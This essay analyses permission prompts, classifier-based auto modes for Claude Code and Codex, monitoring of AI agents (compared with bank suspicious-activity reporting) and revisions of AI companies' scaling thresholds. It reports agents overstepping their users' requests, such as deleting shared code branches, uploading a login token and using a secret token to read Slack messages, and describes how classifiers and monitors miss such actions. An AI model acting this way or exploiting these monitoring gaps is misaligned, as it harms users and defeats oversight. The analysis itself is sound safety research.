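A coding agent works under two kinds of limit. A sandbox is a set of restrictions that the operating system enforces on whatever the agent runs, such as which folders it can write to and whether it can reach the internet. An approval policy determines when the agent must stop and ask for approval. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes both for Codex, the company's coding agent. By default, Codex can write only inside the current project and has no network access, and it asks before writing elsewhere or using the network.

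Claude Code relied mainly on asking the user before acting. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, a launch post from March 2026, says that by default "every file write and bash command asks for approval". (Bash is a standard program for running typed commands.) "Every" is a slight exaggeration, since Anthropic's *Configure permissions* exempts a built-in set of read-only commands.

By design, the approval rule covered nearly every action that could change something, but its purpose was to stop a few harmful ones, like those in Anthropic's log of incidents in which its agents did more than the user intended. In one incident, an agent misread an instruction and deleted shared branches of code. In another, an agent uploaded an engineer's login token to an internal computing cluster. Danger is hard to write into a rule, because a delete command that is harmless in a scratch folder can be disastrous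 on a live server. Software can easily tell whether something is a command, so Anthropic used that as the condition and left users to judge which commands were dangerous, which means the rule protects only users who read the prompts.

### What a 97% approval rate shows

Users accepted 93% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's engineering article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026). By August the figure was 97%, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026). But users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for upcoming work. Anthropic sees this as a sign of approval fatigue, in which people who approve requests all day stop paying attention to what they approve.

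The approval rate alone doesn't show how carefully users read the prompts. If one command in a hundred is dangerous, a perfectly attentive user would approve 99% of commands and a user who never reads them would approve 100%. Real users approve fewer than either, presumably because they also reject commands that are merely unhelpful. The rise from 93% to 97% could mean that users became less careful or that better models proposed fewer bad commands.

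Comparing commands with plans is only a little more informative. People can dislike a plan for many reasons, such as its approach or its length, but they have little reason to dislike a command that runs the tests. One would expect even users who read everything to reject commands less often than plans.

Surveys give more direct evidence of inattention. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, asked 107 software practitioners how they handle permission requests. Of these, 47.7% said they read the requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default (the answers could overlap). A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that careful review defeats the point of a faster tool, because "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

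Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% often approved at least one of seven kinds of action without close review. These included deleting files, reading secrets and accessing the internet. The figure was 61% among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Among developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. This gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavy users might both hear of more incidents and approve more actions this way.

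Neither sample represents all developers. Survey respondents also have some reason to present themselves as careful, so the true rates of inattention may be higher.

### The study of 1,053 testers

To measure whether people catch dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research firm. The testers were told it was a coding study and worked in an environment built for it. They knew the firm was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the firm replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. No dangerous command ran, even if the tester approved it.

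The testers refused 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. The classifier that Anthropic was about to use in their place blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reported how often the testers and the classifier disagreed, so readers can reconstruct the full table of their decisions.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
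| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The most discouraging result for human review is in the second column, where the tester caught only 6 of the 116 commands the classifier missed, or 5%. Having a person check the commands the classifier allowed would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Fatigue could explain the decline. But people who click without reading reach their fiftieth prompt sooner, so unless the firm chose the moment of the swap at random, the later group may also have been careless from the start.

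The study has other limits. The testers had no files of their own to lose, and a developer working on a company's live database may check commands more carefully. But the testers also knew they were being evaluated, which usually makes people more careful. Anthropic was testing its own product and chose what to publish. The study also used only dangerous commands, so it doesn't measure how often the classifier blocks harmless ones. Even so, these limits can't easily explain a gap as large as the one between 13.6% and 89%, at least for clearly dangerous commands.

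People can do considerably better in other conditions. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 participants who reviewed each action individually blocked 59.6% of the overreaching ones. They read plain descriptions, such as buying a $25 lounge pass, instead of commands. They also made only 18 decisions, more than a third of which called for a refusal, whereas a developer may see hundreds of prompts before one that matters.

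The wording of prompts probably accounts for part of the difference. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line, which gives the user less to judge by than a list of proposed edits or a written plan. Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspected line-by-line code changes were less likely to approve destructive commands and requests for secrets.

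### When exemptions swallow the rule

Users who tire of prompts can also stop them by saving allow-rules. A rule saved from a Claude Code prompt is fairly narrow. For a test command, it covers that command, with any additions, only in that project's repository. Many users write broader rules by hand.

Anthropic reported that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had manually created an allow-rule for shell commands. That share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Five percent allowed every shell command, and another 43% allowed an interpreter such as Python with anything after it. Anthropic considers the second kind of rule equivalent in practice to the first, because an interpreter runs whatever program it receives. If both percentages refer to all active users, as the wording suggests, nearly everyone with an allow-rule had one that exempts almost any code. If they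 refer only to users with a rule, about a quarter of all active users had one that broad.

A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that turns off nearly all permission checks. Anthropic recommends this mode only for isolated machines.

These exemptions add to the effect of users' inattention. Suppose that dangerous commands are equally common in all sessions and that users refuse them as often as the testers did, 13.6% of the time. With a quarter of sessions unchecked, requiring approval for every command in the rest would stop about 10% of the dangerous ones (0.75 × 13.6%), and the allow-rules would lower that further. This estimate is rough because some of the unchecked sessions presumably ran on isolated machines where little could go wrong.

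The habit extends beyond one company's customers. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a "sizable minority" of Codex users at OpenAI had allowed every command beginning with the word "python", even though people at an AI company could be expected to know what that rule permits.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 public reports of agents damaging files and found that user review was a factor in 105. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt had too little information for the user to judge the action. These counts don't measure how often automatic approval leads to damage, since people don't file reports when nothing goes wrong. According to the paper, excessive and uninformative prompts lead users to allow everything. If that is right, users exempted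 so many actions from approval because the original rule required approval for so many.

### How auto mode decides

Anthropic's replacement is auto mode, in which a classifier handles most of the requests that used to go to the user. It began as an optional preview in March 2026 and became the default on several paid plans in August. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, it is now the built-in default for interactive sessions in a terminal or in VS Code, a code editor.

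Actions pass through three tiers, and most never reach the classifier.

1. Claude Code lets through actions that can't change anything, such as reading and searching files, along with anything the user's narrow allow-rules permit.
2. It lets the agent edit files inside the project folder, because the user can review and undo those edits with version control.
3. It sends the rest to the classifier, including most shell commands, web requests and changes to files elsewhere on the machine.

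When a user enters auto mode, Claude Code suspends rules that allow arbitrary code to run, including blanket shell access and wildcard rules for interpreters. Otherwise, a rule allowing all Python programs would let them through at the first tier, and the classifier would never check them. Claude Code keeps narrow rules, such as permission to run a specific test command. It doesn't edit the user's settings, and the broad rules apply again when the user leaves auto mode. Anthropic acknowledges that its list of over-broad rules will always be incomplete.

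The classifier works in two stages. First, a model makes a quick yes-or-no judgment, with an instruction to block when in doubt. Most actions pass this stage and run. If the model flags an action, it reviews the same material again, this time reasoning step by step, and makes the final decision.

Both stages receive the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its actions. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent couldn't persuade the classifier to approve an action, and the results because they can contain hostile text from a web page or file. The classifier judges whether the user authorised the specific action, which is a stricter test than whether the action would help. For example, a request to clean up some branches doesn't authorise deleting a whole batch of them.

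When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the refusal and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

The classifier's blocking rules have changed since launch. In March, the default settings contained more than twenty of them. The documentation has since listed seven software versions that added categories, such as disabling a security test or deleting shared temporary files by pattern. Other changes loosened the rules. For example, Claude Code used to block agents from sending changes directly to a project's main branch, but now generally allows it. For users, this is policy drift, because what gets blocked changed while their own settings stayed the same.

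### Fewer false alarms, more misses

Anthropic tested the classifier in March on three sets of actions and published the error rates after each stage.

| Test set | Error measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions by Anthropic staff's agents | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond the user's request | Dangerous actions allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
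| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | Dangerous actions allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage can only release actions that the first stage flagged, so it can reduce false positives but not misses. The sample has only 52 actions, so how many misses the second stage adds is uncertain. Seventeen percent of 52 is about nine actions, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 30%. The sample also includes only actions that an employee refused or that someone flagged later. It excludes overreach that nobody noticed, and the classifier may do better or worse on those actions.

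In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to. Anthropic has tried rewriting the instructions but hasn't found a version whose benefits outweigh its drawbacks.

A false-positive rate of 0.4% per action adds up over a session. If the errors are independent, a session with 200 classified actions has about a 55% chance of at least one false block (1 − 0.996^200). With only the first stage, the same session would average 17 false blocks, close to the 20 that bring back the approval prompts.

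Blocks seem to affect fewer sessions at one company. In *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article on Anthropic's site, the software firm Gusto reports that about 10% of its session transcripts include a block, counting correct blocks. At a rate of 0.4%, the formula gives 10% for sessions with about 26 classified actions. Gusto's sessions may be that short, or its blocks may be concentrated in a few sessions.

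The trade-off is easier to judge by counting actions. Suppose the measured error rates hold and 10 of every 10,000 actions are dangerous (an invented rate).

| Per 10,000 actions | Dangerous actions blocked | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | about 9.3 | about 850 |
| Both stages | about 8.3 | about 40 |

For about every 810 false blocks it avoids, the second stage lets through one dangerous action that the first stage would have blocked. That trade can still be worthwhile, even if a false block requires only one retry and a miss can destroy a production database, because users annoyed by false blocks may turn the checks off. The first stage alone catches 93.4% of dangerous actions and both stages together catch 83%, so using the first stage alone would protect less overall if the extra false blocks led more than about 11% of users to turn the checks off. A quarter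 of sessions already began with the checks off under the old prompts, so a loss of 11% seems quite plausible.

Whether auto mode's 17% miss rate is acceptable depends on what auto mode replaces. Anthropic calls it a substantial improvement for people who had turned off the checks and "arguably a regression" for those who review every action carefully. The later study suggests that few people review so carefully.

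Anthropic has also compared manual approval with auto mode in real use. A model graded the harm in sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. In 6.3% of the manual-approval sessions and 2.4% of the auto-mode sessions, an action that the user hadn't explicitly requested did production-level damage or worse. This is weaker evidence than the tester study, because users choose their mode. Anthropic recommends manual review for high-stakes changes to production systems, so the manual sessions may have involved work where mistakes do more damage. Both percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so they don't measure how often either mode leads to harm overall.

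### OpenAI's reviewer at the sandbox boundary

OpenAI released a similar feature, Auto-review, in April 2026. It also replaces the user's approval with a model's, but it relies much more on the sandbox to determine what needs approval. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes the feature as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", meaning the agent's limits stay the same.

| | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex's Auto-review |
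|---|---|---|
| What runs without review | Read-only actions, edits inside the project, commands under narrow allow-rules | Whatever the sandbox or the user's rules permit |
| What the reviewer receives | User's messages and the agent's actions | User's messages, the agent's visible updates, its actions and their results |
| How it decides | A quick judgment, then reasoning about flagged actions | One review by a reasoning model |
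| Over-broad allow-rules | Claude Code sets them aside | OpenAI advises against them |
| After repeated refusals | Asks the user after 3 in a row or 20 in total | Stops the current task after 3 in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews |

In an illustrative snapshot of OpenAI's internal use, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox and ran without review. Under manual approval, each of the other 720 would have interrupted a user. The reviewer approved 713 of them and refused seven. After four of the refusals the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user, so there were three interruptions instead of 720.

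The reviewer therefore approved 99% of the requests it received, a higher rate than that of Claude Code's users, yet it refused 90.3% of the overreaching actions in a synthetic test. This suggests that an approval rate is a poor measure of a reviewer's attention unless the reviewer is also tested on dangerous cases.

A shell command that stays inside the Codex sandbox gets no review, which is safe only if the user has drawn the boundary well. Anthropic's classifier reviews most shell commands wherever they run, so it depends less on the boundary and more on the model's judgment. Anthropic also offers a sandbox but describes it as high-maintenance because each new capability needs configuring. OpenAI's reviewer receives the results of earlier actions, which give it more context but also expose it to more hostile text.

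Over-broad exemptions remain a weakness in Codex. OpenAI warns in its documentation that a rule allowing all Python commands can remove the boundary where the reviewer checks actions, but it leaves users to write narrower rules. Since many users wrote broad rules to avoid the prompts, Anthropic's approach of suspending those rules seems safer than advising users to narrow them. OpenAI sensibly recommends that users who face too many approvals for routine actions widen the sandbox to include a specific folder or command, instead of relying on the reviewer to approve the same action repeatedly.

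### The prompts that remain

In auto mode, a user can still require Claude Code to ask for approval before running particular commands. Vorwerck describes an engineer at Gusto who leaves auto mode and checks each action by hand when a session touches production systems. A manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, configured auto mode not to approve messages to other people on his behalf. Both reserve manual approval for the few actions that worry them instead of requiring it for every command.

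People may not read rare prompts more carefully, though. In Yan's simulation, a model handled eight routine actions for a second group of 44 participants and left only ten for them to approve or block, including all seven that overstepped the request. They blocked 53.9% of the overstepping actions, a slightly smaller share than the participants who decided on every action.

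## Alert rules and the move to monitoring everything

Approval prompts and subject filters act before anything happens, whereas a monitoring rule usually flags a record afterwards, so a false alarm doesn't interrupt anyone's work. That makes it tempting to flag a lot, but reviewers can read only so many records a day.

### One real case in a thousand alerts

Suppose users have 1,000,000 conversations with a company's model in a day, and 10 of them are harmful. A monitor that detects 99% of the harmful conversations and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones will flag about 10 harmful conversations and about 10,000 harmless ones, so only about one alert in 1,000 is real. This happens even with a good monitor because harmless conversations outnumber harmful ones by about 100,000 to one.

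If each alert takes ten minutes to read, reading them all would take about 209 people working eight-hour days. Suppose the company has 21 reviewers, enough to read about 1,000 alerts, and they pick alerts at random. The table shows what they find at three cut-off scores for the monitor.

| Cut-off (invented numbers) | Harmful flagged | Harmless flagged | Alerts per day | Harmful conversations that reviewers find per day |
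|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 80% | 0.05% | 508 | 8 |
| Middle | 99% | 1% | about 10,000 | 1 |
| Low | 99.9% | 5% | about 50,000 | 0.2 |

At the lowest cut-off, the monitor misses almost nothing, but reviewers find a harmful conversation only about once every five days. If the cut-off is raised to the highest setting, the monitor misses two of the ten harmful conversations and reviewers find the other eight.

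This result depends on the alerts all looking alike. If each alert has a score and reviewers start with the highest, lowering the cut-off only adds alerts to the bottom of the list, so the reviewers still find at least eight.

A second, slower check also helps. If another model rereads the 10,000 alerts from the middle setting and keeps 90% of the harmful ones and 2% of the harmless ones, about 209 alerts remain. Nine of those are harmful, and the reviewers can read all 209. The second check misses one more harmful conversation a day in exchange for fewer false alarms, the same kind of trade-off that Claude Code's two-stage action classifier makes. The gain is smaller if the same innocent features trigger both checks. If the second check kept 30% of the harmless alerts, about 3,000 alerts would remain, and the reviewers would find three harmful conversations a day.

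### Suspicious-activity reports

American banks have worked under a rule like this since 1996. The older currency reports have a fixed dollar trigger, which money launderers avoid by splitting large deposits into smaller ones. The government therefore added the suspicious activity report (SAR), which a bank must file on any activity it considers suspicious. The economist Előd Takáts notes that the authorities left "suspicious" vague on purpose so that launderers could not learn what would trigger a report, but banks could not learn it either.

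The penalties all push banks to report more. According to Takáts's *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (2006), the government fines banks for failing to report transactions that later turn out to be laundering, but never for reporting innocent ones. AmSouth Bank paid $50 million and Riggs Bank $25 million for failing to file reports. Fines have since grown much larger. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) lists over $1.3 billion in civil penalties against three institutions, including TD Bank.

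Filings have also grown, from about 840,000 in 2014 to over 1.1 million in 2019 (Gao et al., 2022). In 2025, banks, savings associations and credit unions alone filed 2.19 million, according to Forvis Mazars' *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026). Casinos, money transmitters and other businesses also file. Forvis Mazars gives a total of 4.1 million for calendar 2025, while FinCEN gives 4.8 million for fiscal 2025. The three-month difference in dates does not easily explain that gap, so it is risky to combine figures from different sources into a single trend.

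In at least one area of banking, most suspicious activity reports (SARs) no longer signal suspicion. The Marijuana Herald's *FinCEN Releases Latest Cannabis Banking Data, Raising Questions Over Reporting Rules* (2025) explains that about 80% of marijuana-related SARs are "limited" filings, in which the bank only records that the customer is a marijuana business.

### The crying-wolf model

Takáts built a formal model of how penalties can produce too many reports. It rests on five assumptions:

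- A report is coarse. The bank can't pass on everything it knows, so the government learns only whether the bank filed one.
- The government fines the bank for missed laundering and for nothing else.
- The bank is never certain whether a transaction is laundering.
- The bank has to pay to monitor transactions before it can report any.
- Nobody can verify afterwards what the bank knew at the time.

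The bank first decides whether to monitor a transaction. If it does, it gets a high or low signal, which is usually right. It then decides whether to report the transaction. The government investigates, usually putting more effort into reported transactions, and fines the bank if it proves laundering that the bank did not report.

Let b be the chance of laundering after the bank has looked at the signal, i the chance that the government uncovers laundering without a report, F the fine and c the cost of filing. The bank reports when

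b × i × F > c

A higher fine therefore makes it worthwhile to report transactions that are less suspicious. Suppose 1% of transactions are laundering and the signal is right 90% of the time. About 11% of transactions give a high signal, and 8.3% of those are laundering, compared with 0.11% of the low-signal ones. If i is 1% and a report costs $100 to file, the bank will report even the low-signal transactions once the fine passes about $8.9 million. It then reports every transaction, so a reported transaction has a 1% chance of being laundering, the same as if the bank had done no screening.

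A fine can also be too small. If monitoring costs $10 a transaction, the bank won't monitor unless the fine is at least about $230,000. Between that minimum and the point where the fine becomes too large, the bank monitors and reports only the high signals, which is what the government wants.

As fines rise in the model, prosecutions first increase and then fall back to where they would be with no fines. Takáts calls this the information Laffer curve, after the idea that tax revenue falls once rates get too high. Society is then worse off than with no fines, because it pays for monitoring and paperwork that give the government no information.

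Two other results are counterintuitive. The more harm laundering does, the lower the fine should be, because greater harm already leads the government to investigate more unreported transactions, and the bank responds to i × F. Cheaper reporting also makes the problem worse. If software cut the cost of a report from $100 to $10, a fine of about $890,000 would be enough to make the bank report everything. Takáts proposes lower fines, a fine-free period for banks that report well, and a fee for each report, which would raise c and make banks pay something for diluting everyone else's reports.

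### Does the evidence fit?

The American figures fit the prediction. Fines rose about sixfold between 1996 and 2001. Filings by deposit-taking institutions grew by about 20,000 a year from 1997 to 2000 and about 45,000 a year from 2001 to 2004. Money-laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined. In 2005 FinCEN complained of "defensive filing", in which banks reported transactions whether or not they were suspicious.

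This evidence is suggestive but weak. It covers one country over a few years, and prosecutors' priorities may have shifted after the attacks of September 2001 for reasons unrelated to the quality of bank reports. The comparison also holds only if the amount of laundering stayed roughly constant. Takáts supports this with estimates, but laundering is hard to estimate because people try hard to hide it.

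*The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) has a better design, and its results point partly the other way. It compares Italian banks' filings before and after on-site inspections with those of other banks. Inspections led banks to file more reports, especially when the authority followed up, and the increase was not confined to low-quality reports. These results are consistent with the model, which also predicts more and better reports while pressure is still moderate, but they show that a rise in filings alone doesn't prove that banks are crying wolf.

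According to FinCEN, the main subject already appeared in a bank report of some kind in 88.6% of the cases that the tax authority's criminal investigators opened in fiscal 2025, but only 11.7% of investigations began with one. Investigators mostly search the reports for people they already suspect, and pointless reports do little harm to a search by name. They do a great deal of harm when someone reads through a queue of reports to find new suspects, which is the situation Takáts's model describes.

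According to the same document, about 20,000 SARs filed in fiscal 2025, or 0.4% of the year's total, named people under investigation in five FBI programmes. The share of useful reports must be higher, since 464 agencies can search the database and a report may prove useful years later, but nobody knows how much higher. *What Suspicious Transaction Reports Actually Capture* (Aziani and Nazzari, 2023) quotes earlier research that found no measurement of how much effort authorities put into analysing the reports they receive.

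American regulators are moving partway towards Takáts's advice. In April 2026, FinCEN (2026) proposed judging banks' programmes by their effectiveness instead of by "mere technical compliance". According to JD Supra's *FinCEN's Proposed AML Regime Changes Focus on Results Not Paper*, FinCEN accepts that no bank can detect and report every illicit transaction. Once a bank has a proper programme, regulators would generally reserve serious action for "significant or systemic failures". In the model's terms, this would lower the expected fine for a single missed transaction.

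Three other banking regulators issued matching proposals in April, and the Federal Reserve followed in July, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026). FinCEN's rule would take effect a year after the final version comes out. The consultancy K2 Integrity points out that it would not change the SAR filing requirements. The rule also has no reporting fee. The law firm Paul, Weiss notes that it encourages banks to use AI for monitoring. If AI also makes reports cheaper to write, the model implies that banks will file more of them.

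### From selected records to all of them

AI companies are widening their monitoring much faster than banks did, and by choice. The automated-research row of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) describes a planned "eyes on everything" state for the company's internal AI development. Anthropic intends to collect and keep logs of all critical development activities in one place and have AI search them for security threats, worrying behaviour by insiders (whether people or AI systems), and training that departs from the published principles for its models. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* sets a target date of January 1, 2027. Roadmap goals are public aims that the company grades itself on, not hard commitments, and Anthropic can decide which activities count as "critical".

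OpenAI went further with Astra, introducing universal monitoring in August 2026 that also covers the model's training and testing. The monitors read the model's written reasoning, and an alert can lead security staff to interrupt the work. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), when the company released Astra in September, it extended similar monitoring to all outside use in which the model operates tools, at "significant compute cost".

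OpenAI has published flag rates from a simulation. It took 54,218 past tasks from its staff's coding agents, had Astra redo the last step of each, and ran its monitor on the results. Severity runs from 0 to 4, with low-severity behaviour including overstating success. Severity 3 is for actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking.

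| Result for Astra | Tasks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Checked by the monitor | 54,218 | 100% |
| Flagged at severity 1 or 2 | about 7,400 | 13.62% |
| Flagged at severity 3 or above | 34 | 0.063% |
| Flagged at severity 4 | 0 | 0% |

At ten minutes each, a person could read the 34 serious flags in under six hours, but reading all the flags would take more than 1,200 hours. So although the monitor covers every task, human review is practical for only about one task in 1,600.

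These rates don't show how often the monitor is right. OpenAI published four examples of severity-3 flags, and they look like real overreach. In one, a user asked Astra to find out why notifications were arriving twice, and Astra took a service's secret token and used it to read Slack messages. But OpenAI picked the examples, so they don't show how many of the other 30 flags were false positives. OpenAI reports that the monitor has fired at severity 4 only by mistake or in synthetic tests.

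Anthropic's roadmap gives no comparable alert volumes or error rates for its own monitoring, but it does describe one universal check that produced almost no alerts. Anthropic put digital signatures on all the text its models generate internally, and the check has caught one very rare and harmless fault. Signatures can cover everything without producing more alerts than people can review because they test an exact condition. A monitor for "concerning behaviour" has to make a judgment in each case, and across millions of cases it will get many of them wrong.

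### Who decides what to read

The best argument for recording everything is that a narrow trigger catches only what its author thought of. If a company logs only the sessions that touch its model weights, an agent that tampers with training data leaves no record. Complete logs also let investigators go back over earlier activity once there is a suspect. As with the tax investigators, a record that nobody would have picked out at the time can then become useful.

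Recording a session doesn't protect anyone until a person or an automated system acts on it. OpenAI's system ranks its alerts, and only those with the highest priority page the security team. The company says it expects the ranking to become more precise. The threshold between a page and a less urgent note is a narrow trigger, much like the ones that universal monitoring was supposed to replace, but it determines what gets read rather than what gets recorded.

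That is still an improvement, in my judgment of the numbers above, only where the later choice is better informed.

Recording every session is usually better than recording only those that trigger an alert rule. A monitor that reads a whole session has more information to work with than a rule applied before the session is recorded. Recording everything also lets the company later review sessions it hadn't planned to read.

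The crying-wolf incentive should also be weaker inside a company than between a bank and the government. A bank that files a useless report leaves the government to read it. At OpenAI or Anthropic, the same employer runs the monitor and pays the reviewers, so it has a reason to avoid useless alerts. Its monitor can also give reviewers a score and an explanation, whereas Takáts assumes a yes-or-no report. The incentive would return if a law fined AI companies for every incident they failed to report to an agency but not for reporting too much.

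Anthropic hopes to ease the shortage of reviewers' time by automating the review. By January 2027 it wants a system that investigates misuse "with minimal or no human involvement", starting with possible cyberattacks on some of its products. Machines can read far more alerts than people, but automation doesn't change the base rates. In the earlier example, 200 of the 209 alerts that remained after the second check were harmless. An automated investigator that closed accounts based on such alerts would mostly close the accounts of innocent people.

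OpenAI found that Astra's written reasoning gives monitors less evidence of misbehaviour than its predecessor's did, so monitors can miss a larger share of it even when they cover every case.

Companies also stop running checks that turn up nothing. Anthropic used to check a representative sample of its later-stage training data against its published principles. The company no longer does this routinely because the check found nothing that existing reviews had missed, and a recent rerun again flagged nothing. Dropping it was reasonable given limited attention, but when a check never flags anything, either the data may be clean or the check may be unable to detect the problem.

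### The cost to people in the records

Under wide monitoring, machines and sometimes people read the records of users who did nothing wrong. In banking, one false report of money laundering concerned Bob Dole, the former Senate majority leader and presidential candidate. Such records can also be shared widely. Authorised users searched FinCEN's data more than 63.9 million times in fiscal 2025.

Monitoring at AI companies affects both staff and customers. Anthropic's plan covers human insiders as well as AI systems, and an automated monitor now checks every session in which an outside customer has Astra use tools, however ordinary the task.

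Monitoring for patterns also requires companies to keep data longer than they would for a single check. Anthropic points out that stopping a coordinated attack can require looking for patterns across many users and interactions, and most of those users will be innocent. In March 2026 it finished an internal report on how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards. In May it said it was working on a major project to change retention for "certain future models" for safety reasons, and promised a public explanation. Those are probably the most capable models, so customers who want the strongest model may have to let Anthropic keep more of their data. The roadmap doesn't specify how long the company would keep the data or who could read it, and how much privacy customers would lose depends mostly on those two details.

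## How published thresholds have been rewritten

Anthropic's policy lists its plan to log all its critical development work under one threshold, the one for automated AI research. The company added that threshold in October 2024, rewrote it four times by July 2026, and announced in November 2026 that it had met the threshold. Nobody outside Anthropic had to agree to the changes. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose a new version, and the board approves it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body within the company's structure.

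### What a company can do with a threshold that covers everything

The simplest response is to keep the threshold's wording and apply the safeguards to every model. Anthropic did this when it moved its Opus and Sonnet lines to ASL-3, as did OpenAI when it rated all three GPT-5.6 models High. This is usually the most expensive choice, but an unchanged rule lets outsiders keep comparing ratings over time.

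A company can also raise the threshold, so that a model needs more ability before the same safeguards apply. Anthropic's 2023 policy required ASL-3 safeguards for a model that showed early signs of being able to copy itself to other computers and keep running without help. In October 2024, Anthropic turned this threshold into a "checkpoint" because it had concluded that this level of ability did not need ASL-3. A model that reaches the checkpoint gets more tests, and staff speed up work on stronger safeguards, but ASL-3 no longer applies automatically.

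Splitting a threshold creates a lower level with lighter safeguards and a higher one with heavier safeguards. Suppose a single threshold covers all ten of a company's models. After a split, all ten might meet the lower level and three the higher one, so the company can again distinguish between its models by threshold, though every model is still covered. Anthropic split its automated-research threshold this way in March 2025.

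Finally, a company can drop a threshold. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, and Anthropic dropped the lower of its two research thresholds in February 2026.

A company can also reduce its burden by narrowing the safeguard instead of changing the threshold. On May 14, 2025, eight days before it launched Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard. The standard still covered the same models but no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, such as skilled employees with access to the model's weights.

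### Anthropic's policy, from 1.0 to 3.4

Anthropic published version 1.0 in September 2023, and version 3.4 was still current on December 2, 2026. The table lists the changes that affect coverage.

| Version | Change | Effect on coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Tests after six months of improvements instead of three | Narrower |
| 2.0 | Sixfold safety buffer replaced by a case that the model is "sufficiently far" from the threshold | Cannot be told from the text |
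| 2.0 | Self-replication threshold becomes a checkpoint | Narrower |
| 2.0 | Automated-research threshold added | Wider |
| 2.1, March 2025 | Research threshold split in two | About the same in total |
| 2.1 | Threshold added for help to state weapons programmes | Wider |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Sophisticated insiders excluded from ASL-3 security | Same models, weaker safeguard |
| 3.0, February 2026 | One research threshold replaces two | Narrower |
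| 3.0 | Sabotage threshold added; radiological and nuclear weapons removed | Wider for one risk, narrower for the others |
| 3.0 | Escalating safety levels and implied pause end | Lighter consequence for future crossings |
| 3.3, May 2026 | Novel-weapons threshold rewritten | Cannot be told |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Research threshold rewritten | Narrower on one reading, wider on another |

Version 1.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required new tests whenever a model's effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods) grew fourfold, or after three months of improvements made after training. Anthropic finished one round three days late in 2024 and disclosed the delay. Version 2.0 kept the fourfold rule but extended the three-month interval to six. Anthropic said the old schedule had made its teams test often at the expense of testing well. If the fourfold rule isn't triggered,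 the change cuts the required rounds from four a year to two.

Version 3.0 changed the schedule. Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its public models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks. It also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a much more capable model. These changes widened coverage to include some unreleased models, even though reports can be six months apart.

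The buffer in version 1.0 was meant to give warning while a model still needed six times as much effective compute to reach the dangerous ability. Anthropic retested at every fourfold increase, so a model just outside the buffer at one test would still be short of that ability at the next. But this works only if someone can measure how far a model is from an ability that no model has yet reached. In its review of the policy's first year, Anthropic disclosed that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the buffer, and that its methods could not predict the buffer with confidence.

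Removing the buffer should narrow coverage, because models within it no longer trigger anything. But version 2.0 also required Anthropic to make an affirmative case that a model was far enough below the threshold. Anthropic later put Opus 4 under ASL-3 because of this requirement. The net effect on coverage depends on how far "sufficiently far" is, which the policy does not specify.

**Automated research.** In March 2025, Anthropic split its AI R&D threshold into AI R&D-4, for models that can do the work of an entry-level researcher, and AI R&D-5, for models that can dramatically accelerate AI progress. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy removed AI R&D-4 two weeks after Anthropic reported that the threshold was hard to rule out for Claude Opus 4.6. The remaining threshold was a model that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year", which had been Anthropic's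 working definition of AI R&D-5.

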